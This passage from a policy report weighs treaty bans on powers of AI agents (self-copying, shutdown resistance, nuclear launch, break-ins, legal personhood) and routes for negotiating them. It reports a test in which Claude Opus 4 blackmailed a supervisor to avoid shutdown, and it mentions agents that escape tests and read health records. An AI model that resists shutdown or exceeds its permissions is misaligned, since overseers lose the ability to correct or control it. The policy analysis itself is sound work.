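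An automatic nuclear response could start a war over a faulty sensor, with nobody able to call it off. A state that feared a surprise attack might still object to banning one, on the grounds that it would deter attackers, who could not prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders. A more serious objection is that the ban may not remove the danger, because a president who makes the final decision could still be acting on a machine's mistake if AI filters the warning data. Guterres called the possible integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communications systems a recipe for catastrophe. The treaty could therefore bar agents from the decision and also set conditions for warning systems, such as requiring confirmation from a source that does not depend on the same AI.

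The argument against letting agents attack people rests on human accountability as well as irreversible harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). General laws of war already apply to such weapons, but no treaty specifically bars them. The November talks in Geneva ended without a commitment to negotiate binding rules.

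The military objection to limits is that they help adversaries who don't adopt them. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding pledge affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not.

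A narrower ban would sacrifice less military capability. Türk recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings, which would still allow systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The dilemma would remain, however, because an army might still want machines that attack soldiers.

The Global Call's organisers use the phrase "without meaningful human control", which also leaves a lot open to interpretation. A commander might approve a list of a hundred names compiled by an agent, or only the area where it may search for targets. Both arrangements could count as meaningful control unless the treaty specified what the commander must know and decide about each attack. And if governments excluded military uses from the whole treaty, they would have to make an exception for the bans on nuclear launch and attacks on people, or put those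 bans in a separate agreement.

### Copying, shutdown and break-ins

If an agent copies itself to other computers, switching off the original may not stop the copies. If it improves itself, testers who approved one version know less about the next. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* supports a ban on both by citing agreement among Chinese and American scientists, whereas it can cite agreement between two governments for a ban on AI control of nuclear launch. It also cites expert forecasts from 2024 that gave 2027 as the median date by which AI systems could replicate and spread on the internet by themselves.

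A broad ban on AI agents copying or improving themselves would stop useful work that carries little danger. Ordinary software already makes copies of itself. An online shop may start fifty copies of its customer-service agent on a busy afternoon and delete them in the evening. Developers also use AI to write code, which can include the code for the next model. The organisers' example would allow replication or significant improvement with "explicit human authorization". The shop could approve a maximum number of copies on named machines, and the developer could approve each new version after testing it, rather than every line of code. Agents would be barred from making copies or improvements beyond what a person had approved.

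The word "capable" causes more trouble because the example would prohibit systems capable of replicating without authorisation, whether or not anyone lets them do it. A program can easily copy a file if it has the file and a server to send it to, so the ban could cover any coding agent that could reach its own model weights. Security measures that keep the weights out of reach might take an agent outside the ban, but only if the treaty defined capability in terms of the whole set-up, including those measures.

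An agent that resisted shutdown would also prevent later correction. Under the termination principle in the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society document, people should shut down any AI system if they can no longer ensure meaningful control over it. There is some experimental evidence of such resistance. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a test to avoid being shut down.

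But owners do not usually give an agent permission to resist them, so a rule about which permissions people may grant would achieve little. The treaty would need to bar developers from releasing a model that resists shutdown in agreed tests, and bar operators from designing a system to evade its controls. It would also have to allow for agents that cannot safely stop at once. A system steering a ship, for example, should follow a procedure written in advance by a person for handing over to the crew or bringing the ship to a safe halt.

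The organisers' wording would ban developing systems that people cannot "immediately" terminate after losing control. Meeting this requirement is difficult but possible for a single running copy. If it also covers every copy of a model, it might forbid releasing weights publicly at all, because no one can terminate every downloaded copy. A treaty should define "system" explicitly rather than leave the definition to a court.

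Breaking into other people's systems is already a crime in many countries. According to Just Security, international law also forbids states to use agents in ways that violate another state's sovereignty, and voluntary UN norms call for the protection of critical infrastructure. The case for a further ban is that these rules mostly punish a person after a break-in, and an agent may act in ways that nobody intended.

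Security firms would object, with good reason, that clients pay them to break into systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. The owner's consent distinguishes this work from crime, so the treaty could bar break-ins without consent and require a human to approve the targets of an authorised test. These rules would give defenders most of what they need, but they would not stop criminals who ignore the treaty.

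The Global Call's organisers propose a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. One of their criteria is whether an agent finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The danger is real, but a tester could not measure it by examining the agent alone. The same agent might meet this criterion in a country with neglected computer systems but not elsewhere.

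### Running critical infrastructure

An error in a power grid or water system can hurt thousands of people at once. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists operating critical infrastructure without human oversight as an unacceptable use. The phrase "without human oversight" matters because operators have relied on automatic controls for decades. A protective switch that cuts off a damaged power line has to act in a fraction of a second, and waiting for an engineer would allow the damage it is meant to prevent.

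A complete ban would also give up benefits, such as spotting a failing transformer early or balancing supply when the wind drops. The treaty could instead regulate each kind of act separately. An agent could make routine adjustments within fixed limits under general conditions, but a planned power cut to a hospital district, or a change to the safety limits, would need a person's approval. Operators would have to keep staff who could run the system without the agent. Training those staff costs money, and their skills will fade if the agent does all the work, so regulators would need to watch them practise.

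Just Security recommends a similar combination of design limits on what an agent can do and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It argues more broadly that existing law and norms already supply many of the tools for governing agents. That is persuasive for infrastructure, where regulators can add a condition to an operator's licence, but less so for self-copying, since the law would have to apply before anyone had suffered harm.

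### Property and legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to have legal rights and duties. It allows companies, as well as human beings, to own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI agent with legal personality could own the money it earned and use it to rent the computers it ran on, which would make the agent harder to stop.

American legislators worry more about blame. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wants to stop companies from blaming the AI when their self-driving cars cause crashes. "It should not have any more rights than a hammer would," he said, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

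Four US states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho acted in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains that these laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Tennessee's bill became law on 28 April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, although The Regulatory Review's article still listed it as pending in June. The law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and every type of machine from the state code's definition of "person".

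Other states have made less progress. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill by 94 votes to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that Maynard hoped to revive some of his ideas. Ohio's bill is still in committee, according to the legal tracker Ungovr. Missouri's bill, which a Senate committee heard in March, would also stop AI from serving as a company's manager or director, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

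A law that only denies software legal personhood would still let somebody register a company, put money in its account and have an agent make every decision. The agent would then control property that the company owns. A treaty that barred agents from owning property would therefore also need to require such companies to have a human director who could overrule the agent and would answer for the company.

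Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, argues in the Regulatory Review article that the state laws are too categorical. Some of the bills declare that AI has no consciousness, though scientists have not settled the question. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The laws and bills have no expiry date and do not require scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

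Laws that deny personhood to AI also face a consistency argument. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that states with such laws have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Some supporters justify embryo personhood by what an embryo could become, and the article raises the question of why a similar argument would not apply to AI. A legislator could answer that predictions about embryos and AI are not equally certain, but that answer would weaken if the evidence about AI changed.

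A treaty could avoid most of this dispute by stating that agents may not own property, hold accounts in their own name or control companies, and that people or firms remain liable for what agents do. None of those rules requires a view on consciousness. Ohio's bill combines the questions of consciousness and legal status. *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (Meeker, 2025) summarises it as declaring AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and denying them any form of legal personhood.

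Compulsory insurance for operators could provide a fund for people harmed by an agent, even when its owner had disappeared. The remaining practical case for giving agents legal personality is that requiring them to hold their own insurance and assets would provide the same fund. But legal personality could also let a company avoid liability for a risky agent by leaving the agent with almost no money.

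### Judging, governing and voting

Supporters of Tennessee's law were concerned about elections as well as liability. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office.

Voting is the clearest case for a ban. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely ratified human rights treaty, gives the right to vote to citizens. If agents could vote too, anyone who could afford a million copies could outvote a city. Even an agent that only expressed its owner's wishes would give her an extra vote, when she can already express those wishes with her own.

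Governing is harder to regulate because a human can hold the office while an agent does the work. A mayor could promise to follow a chatbot's every instruction, and rules about who may stand for election would not prevent this. The treaty could require a named official to make and explain decisions that affect people's rights, although the official could still copy both the decision and the explanation from an agent.

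Banning agents from deciding court cases would hurt people who wait years for a hearing. An agent might settle a dispute over a €300 deposit in an afternoon, and both sides might prefer that to waiting two years for a human judge. The treaty could permit this when both sides agree and either can appeal to a human judge. In cases involving imprisonment, deportation or child custody, an agent could organise the evidence, but a human judge should decide and give the reasons. A defendant should be judged by somebody who can understand what the sentence will mean.

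### One ban, three wordings

Suppose the negotiators agree that agents should not be able to cause large financial losses without a human decision. They could write the ban in terms of what an agent can do, what its owner lets it do, or what happens as a result:

- **Capability:** No one may develop or run an agent capable of transferring more than €10,000 without human approval.
- **Permission:** No one may give an agent authority to make a transfer of more than €10,000 without human approval.
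- **Result:** No one may run an agent that causes anyone to lose more than €10,000.

The plumbing firm's agent, with a €500 limit on each payment, shows how differently these rules work.

| Wording | The agent pays a real €400 bill | It pays fifty fake invoices of €400 each | It uses a password from the inbox to take €20,000 from a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Illegal, because the model could make a larger transfer | Illegal before the first payment | Illegal before the theft |
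| Permission | Legal | Legal, because each payment is under the limit | The owner has not broken the rule |
| Result | Legal | Illegal from the 26th invoice | Illegal, but only after the money has gone |

The capability wording prevents the theft by banning the agent and almost every other agent that can operate a banking website. Negotiators could soften it by counting the card limit as part of the agent's capability, but then the rule would work much like the permission wording and have the same gap.

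A bank can enforce the permission wording automatically, and the plumber can understand it. A daily total would deal with the fake invoices. The password case is harder, because the agent used access that nobody had knowingly granted. The result wording covers that case, but the plumber can't know in advance whether her agent is legal under it. She could also be punished for a harmless choice, such as paying a deposit to a supplier who went bankrupt the next day.

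For agents that move money, the best agreement would probably limit how much they may transfer per payment and per day, and use the outcome to determine who compensates the victim. A limit on capabilities makes more sense for an agent that can defeat a bank's security, since a spending limit would not stop it.

Loose wording can change what a ban does even when everyone agrees on its aim. Ohio's bill would stop AI systems from managing bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. If "managing" means controlling an account as its owner would, the plumber's agent could still pay her bills. If it includes paying bills from her account, her agent would be illegal in Ohio. The definition of AI in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* also includes software that simulates human problem-solving, which might cover an ordinary program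 that schedules payments. A representative of Missouri's Chamber of Commerce warned that unclear definitions in that state's bill could lead to lawsuits and drive away investment.

### When a ban outlasts its reasons

Negotiators in 2026 would be writing rules for agents that nobody has built yet. If they barred agents from a task because current models make too many mistakes, the ban could later keep people from a safer service. Human errors that an agent would have avoided might then hurt patients or passengers, and these harms are easy to overlook because no incident report records them.

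A ban can also discourage more than it prohibits. In The Regulatory Review, Rost recalls the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which stopped an American health agency from using certain funds to promote gun control. He reports that funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%, and that the shortage lasted 24 years, although the amendment did not forbid such research. Rost admits the comparison is imperfect, because the state laws on AI personhood do not restrict research money. Still, if negotiators ban agents from making life-and-death decisions, a hospital's lawyers may take that as a reason to avoid diagnostic software as well.

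Rost would keep the ban on legal personhood for now but require legislators to revisit it. His suggestions include having such a law expire after ten years unless the legislature renews it, and requiring a review if a scientific body finds that the evidence has materially changed. He also points to Britain, which set up a standing committee to advise Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops.

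Expiry dates and reviews suit some bans better than others. A ten-year limit makes sense for a rule about property or infrastructure, where experience may show that the danger was smaller than people feared. A ban on voting by agents does not depend on their reliability, so better test results would not be a reason to reopen it. For bans on self-copying and resisting shutdown, a review is useful but automatic expiry would be dangerous. If renewal needed every party's consent, one state that wanted its agents to have these powers could end the ban for everyone by refusing.

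## Choosing the type of agreement and where to negotiate it

A list of conditions and bans binds nobody until governments give it legal form and other governments accept it. Governments can choose among five routes, and their choice affects which states join, how soon the rules apply and whether anyone outside government can influence them.

| Route | Whom it binds | Speed of an earlier example | Who negotiates | Where the public could take part |
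|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with later protocols | States that ratify each text | Climate: 15 months for the convention, over five more years for the first protocol | Potentially all governments | At each ratification and at regular conferences |
| Short treaty of bans | States that ratify it | Landmines: 14 months from launch to signing | Willing governments, sometimes with campaigners in the room | Mostly before signing |
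| Existing international law | Nearly all states already | No negotiation, but a court case can take years | Nobody, though courts and governments interpret it | Through lawsuits and complaints |
| Club with conditional market access | Firms that sell to its members | EU AI Act: about three years from proposal to adoption | The members | Through the members' legislatures |
| US–China deal that others join | The two states, then any that join | 1963 nuclear test ban: under two weeks of final talks | Very few governments | When other states decide whether to join |

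Most of these examples concern weapons or pollution, so their dates are only a rough guide. There is one finished treaty on AI itself to learn from.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, and it lets countries outside Europe join its treaties. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding international treaty on AI. In September 2019, the organisation set up a committee to study the idea of such a treaty, and the convention opened for signature five years later.

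The fullest assessment is *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank. It draws on documents and seven interviews, most of them with people who took part in the negotiations. The serious bargaining took only about a year, from spring 2023 to March 2024. Before that, the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks while EU governments worked out their position on the EU's AI law.

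The convention obliges its parties to apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI, from a system's design to its retirement. It lists principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability, and lets each party decide how to put them into law. Parties must also assess AI's risks to rights and democracy, and their authorities should be able to ban or suspend particular uses.

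Some of the convention's duties are more concrete. If a ministry used an agent to decide claims for housing benefit, it would have to tell claimants that they were dealing with AI, give them information about the system and let them challenge the decision before a competent authority. But the convention has no specific rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on, or for agents themselves. It doesn't require tests before release or prohibit any particular power.

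One of the hardest disputes was over how far the treaty should cover companies. The Biden administration had no statute that let it regulate AI companies in general, so it would accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms working on their behalf. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover all companies unless a state opted out. The American position largely prevailed, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies that are not working for a public authority or take other measures.

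Hoxtell sometimes describes this as leaving the private sector out, which slightly overstates it. Even a party that does not apply the principles to companies must address the risks companies create, in line with the convention's purpose. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show how much freedom this leaves. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". Once Norway and Ukraine had both ratified, a plumbing firm's AI agent would come under the convention's principles in Norway, while Ukraine might try to meet its obligation by issuing guidance.

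Perhaps surprisingly, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly to keep out governments that abuse human rights, which would not accept the obligation. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, so the final text exempts national security activities. It adds an understanding that these activities will respect international law, which states already had to do.

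The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during training and testing. A government could argue that the convention did not cover the Medicare case because an agent reading aggregate health statistics interfered with nobody's rights.

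### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, counting the EU as one, and only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU completed ratification on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the other four ratifications must come from states that are.

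The treaty is therefore not in force in December 2026. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified it together in the last week of October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

Hoxtell expects the convention's loose, technology-neutral wording to help it last and attract members, but expects its exemptions to limit what it achieves. Hoxtell also warns that the convention could become a purely European instrument unless states outside Europe ratify it, and considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The four states that have signed since Hoxtell's assessment came out (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania) are all members of the Council of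 Europe, which supports the warning.

The negotiations were not very open either. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the plenary meetings, but governments excluded them from the drafting group and classified its documents. The representatives could not show those documents to their own members, and they had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Officials said secrecy allowed franker talks and prevented leaks.

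Civil society groups still won a duty to carry out impact assessments. Company representatives largely stopped attending the plenaries after the July 2023 draft, because they had seen that the treaty would require little of them. People negotiating rules on agents can take this as a warning that if companies lose interest, the rules probably do not cover them.

States could still use the convention as a base for an agreement on agents. Once it is in force, a conference of its parties will oversee it and could adopt protocols, which might set out the conditions and barred powers. Any state can join and would have an equal voice in the conference. But the states that ratify early, most of them probably European, will write the conference's rules of procedure. China, India and Russia took no part in the original negotiations and may not want to build on a text others wrote.

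### What governments asked for in September 2026

In September 2026, governments proposed working through the United Nations instead. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control. The original text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 leaders as signatories, from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Others can still sign, but neither the United States nor China was among the first to do so.

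The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

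The Call addresses its first request, for mandatory testing, to the companies themselves, but testing is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. Garekar describes the declaration as a call for binding government oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in it. The declaration also does not mention a treaty, barred powers or any role for ordinary citizens in the decisions.

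Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that admit them. No state has offered anything similar for AI through the Call, so the comparison describes an ambition.

Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further, telling the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also wanted rigorous testing before deployment and ways to intervene when autonomous systems go wrong. At the same session, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework.

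Balakrishnan named the IAEA and the ITU as possible models for a new institution, but the two do very different work. The ITU sets technical standards that companies mostly follow because their equipment has to work with everybody else's. The IAEA checks whether states are keeping promises they might want to break. Rules on agents' identity credentials would suit an ITU-like body, whereas a ban on uncontrolled self-copying would need something closer to the IAEA, because a developer could gain by cheating.

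Singapore's proposal is still an idea to explore and has no agreed text. It is attractive because governments could accept general principles and a permanent institution before settling what counts as an agent. They could then write separate protocols, for example one on identity and incident reports and another on powers agents may not have. A state that disliked the second protocol could still join the first.

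The UN's climate convention shows the risk of leaving binding limits to a later agreement. Governments negotiated the convention between February 1991 and May 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, the first agreement under it with binding emissions targets, was adopted in December 1997 but entered into force only in 2005. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. If negotiations on AI agents began in 2027 and followed a similar timetable, the first binding limits would enter into force around 2041.

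Governments moved much faster to protect the ozone layer. They agreed a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the protocol entered into force in 1989. They were dealing with a small group of chemicals that relatively few companies made and that chemists could measure. Frontier models also come from a few companies, which helps. But an agent's permissions vary by customer, and nobody can measure them where the model is made.

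A slow framework has one advantage for the public. Because the parties meet regularly and negotiate each protocol separately, people who missed the first negotiation can influence the next one. But if all the important decisions are left to protocols that governments keep postponing, the public will be consulted often on very little of substance.

### A short treaty of bans

Governments could skip the framework and agree on only a few prohibitions. A short treaty might bar agents from deciding to use nuclear weapons, copying themselves without approval, or breaking into other people's systems. Negotiators would not have to settle rules on insurance or the format of logs, and citizens could read the whole text in a few minutes.

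The Mine Ban Treaty is the best precedent for negotiating an agreement quickly. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of the following year. They did so in December 1997, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999. The organisers worked outside the usual UN disarmament forum, where any member could block a decision. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took part in the talks, which gave people outside government much more influence than they had in the Council of Europe's drafting group.

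The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be similarly weak, because it would bind the governments with the least control over frontier models. It might still help to establish that giving AI agents certain powers is unacceptable, and its parties could stop banks, hospitals and armies on their own territory from doing so.

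Governments can agree more easily to ban something before it is widely used. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had come to depend on them. Few people have yet given AI agents the vote or control of a court, so governments would give up little by banning those powers. Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban because armies already value them.

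A treaty containing only bans would not address most of the ordinary dangers. The plumbing firm's agent, for example, would hold none of the banned powers but could still pay fake invoices, and the treaty would not help a supplier find out who was responsible for the agent. Governments would also have to agree on definitions and a way to check compliance, which would use up some of the time saved by writing a short text.

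### Using the law that already exists

Some critics think governments don't need to wait for a treaty. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, argues that existing law already provides much of what is needed to govern agents. Examples include the rules on sovereignty, the UN cyber norms mentioned earlier, and states' duties to protect human rights.

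Matthias Spielkamp, director of the civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the Call for Control, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he instead wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer attacks, and to hold developers liable. He believes that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible conduct.

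Human rights law also lets individuals challenge their governments, which most treaties do not. In November 2016 an association of older Swiss women asked their government to do more about climate change, because heatwaves threatened their health. The Swiss courts rejected their case, but in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed to protect them adequately. The Court relied on the right to private and family life in a 1950 convention that does not mention the climate. People harmed by an AI agent might use the same right to argue that their government should have regulated it.

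But the women's case took more than seven years, and the judgment binds only Switzerland. Human rights treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people on its own territory or under its control. If an American company's agent read an Australian's records, the Australian could complain about Australia's failure to secure them, but would find it much harder to hold the United States responsible.

Defenders of the existing rules concede gaps such as the lack of direct duties on companies and of a central enforcer. A dispute between states may also never reach a judge, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

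Spielkamp is right that governments could act now, and they can enforce existing laws while negotiating a treaty. His remedy works best where the conduct is already illegal and the prosecutor can reach the company. It would do little about an agent that copies itself to rented servers, since renting servers and copying files are both legal. It also depends on the United States choosing to prosecute its own leading companies. New rules are therefore necessary for some powers of AI agents, even if existing law is the quickest answer to a break-in.

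### Selling to Europe on Europe's terms

A group of states could instead make their shared rules a condition of doing business with their citizens. The EU's AI Act already works this way. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and in some cases when only the system's output is used in the EU. An American developer that wants German customers has to follow the Act, even though it can ignore a treaty that the United States has not ratified.

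The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of manipulation and social scoring, and sets stricter duties for riskier uses. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the percentage applies to worldwide sales, a company can't make the fine trivial by keeping its European business small.

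The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. The process took longer than the landmines treaty but produced far more detailed rules, with regulators to enforce them. EU citizens elect the Parliament that voted on the law. People in Kenya or Australia had no vote, even though the EU's market power can spread its rules to their countries, where companies may use the same model with the same safeguards.

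A club of countries could give that say to more people. For example, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, whose leaders all backed the Call for Control, could agree on tests for agents and on incident reporting. A company would submit its results once, and every club member would accept them. Smaller countries would have more influence over the rules than if each copied the AI Act, and companies would have less paperwork than under five separate laws. World Trade Organization rules generally prevent WTO members from treating one country's suppliers worse than another's, with some exceptions, so applying the same tests to all companies would be legally safer for the club than excluding all those from non-member states.

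This leverage depends on companies wanting access. A developer could withhold its strongest agents from the club, leaving members' hospitals and businesses with weaker ones. Members' own companies would then press them to relax the rules. If the developer released the model's weights openly, people in member countries could still download the model, as the earlier discussion of DeepSeek showed.

Besides its military and security exemption, the Act leaves out most research and testing before a system reaches the market. It still covers tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue over whether it applies to an agent that escapes from a closed test. A club drafting new rules should expressly cover such escapes and require developers to report them to the affected country.

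The EU's experience shows that domestic law and treaties can support each other. EU negotiators accepted a vague Council of Europe convention partly because the AI Act would apply to companies in Europe regardless. The EU now uses the Act to carry out its duties under the convention. Countries without such a law have to build enforcement from scratch, and some lack the money and staff to do it.

### A deal between the two leading powers

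The United States and China could also agree on limits between themselves and invite others to join. This would bring most frontier developers under the rules at once, which no other route guarantees. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, but not to negotiate a treaty.

A few powers can reach an agreement quickly once their leaders want one. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in Moscow to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It entered into force that October, and more than a hundred other states joined. The negotiators built on years of failed talks, and the three governments reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were harder to detect. France and China refused to sign, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere later in the 1960s.

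The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 began in a similar way, with drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed before other states finished negotiating the text. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, commits them to pursue disarmament and forbids other parties to acquire such weapons. In November 2026, members of the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution calling for an international agreement, modelled on this treaty, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

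Copying the treaty closely could divide the world into countries that are allowed to build the strongest models and countries that are not. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a lasting agreement must give every state a real stake, not just those with the "most advanced models, the deepest pockets or the largest set of armaments". Many non-nuclear states accepted inequality in 1968 because they feared a world with dozens of nuclear powers. They might be less willing to accept it for a technology that their hospitals, schools and businesses want to use.

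This route also gives the public the least say. Two governments would bargain in private, and citizens elsewhere could influence the result only by persuading their own parliament to accept or reject a finished text. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing only on the most urgent bans, such as keeping agents out of nuclear decisions, and leaving the conditions for civilian agents to a wider negotiation.

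### Finding a forum

The UN has some of the bodies needed for a wider negotiation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess the evidence without prescribing policy, and published their first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day of the Call for Control, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

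The Dialogue is a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. It met in Geneva in July 2026, and its next session is reportedly due in May 2027. It is the most inclusive of the possible forums because every UN member can attend, but it cannot adopt a treaty. The Dialogue and the panel are both confined to non-military AI. The panel could assess evidence on civilian agents that copy themselves, but a ban on letting agents launch nuclear weapons or choose people to attack would have to start elsewhere.

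The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by passing a resolution that sets out what the treaty should cover, who can attend and when negotiators should finish. It has scheduled a meeting on AI for 15 December 2026, but a debate without such a resolution would not start negotiations. The Assembly passed a resolution to negotiate the nuclear weapons ban in December 2016, by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions, and the treaty was ready the following July. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not stop an AI negotiation by voting against it, but it would be free to ignore the resulting treaty.

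A UN treaty could be weaker than one among like-minded states. Hoxtell, citing an interview with a civil society representative, warns that governments opposed to a strong regional treaty may start a rival process at the UN to weaken its standards, as happened with cybercrime. But a European treaty that China never joins offers little protection against Chinese AI agents. Supporters of strict rules would do better to take part in the UN negotiation and keep their own stricter laws, provided the UN text sets minimum standards and lets parties go further.

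Governments could also combine a framework convention with a short list of bans, so they would not have to wait years for the first binding limit. One model is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened for signature with three protocols attached and required states to accept at least two of them to join. A ban on blinding lasers was added later as a fourth protocol. An agreement on agents could open with one protocol on identity, suspension and incident reports and another barring agents from a few powers, and require every party to accept both.

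The 1980 convention also shows the drawback of deciding only by consensus. A few objectors can hold up the rest, and its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a ban. The resolution that opens talks on agents should therefore let negotiators adopt the text by a vote if consensus fails. It should also give the public and civil society groups access to the drafts while there is still time to change them.

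## Writing public rights into the agreement

Seeing the drafts helps people only while governments are negotiating. For people to influence later decisions too, such as whether a company may release a new agent, the treaty has to give them rights they can use once it is in force. A treaty between states can do this, as the Swiss climate case showed. Each party grants the right in its own law, and under some treaties people can also complain to an international body when their government breaks the treaty.

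The best model for AI agents is the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty adopted in 1998 and in force since 2001. It covers decisions about projects such as refineries and nuclear plants, where companies and officials would otherwise decide alone and the neighbours would bear much of the risk. Uzbekistan became its 48th party in March 2025, according to the Government of Uzbekistan. The United States and China are not parties, so the convention offers no evidence that the leading AI powers would accept such rights for the public.

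### The three Aarhus rights

The first right is access to information. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority has a month to answer, or two if the request is large or complicated, and must explain a refusal in writing. It can withhold trade secrets, but it must release emissions information that is relevant to protecting the environment.

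A similar right would not have told Australians about the Medicare breach in August 2026, because it applies to information that officials hold, and by the government's account only OpenAI knew about the breach then. A treaty on agents would therefore also need the reporting duties described earlier, or officials might have no information to release.

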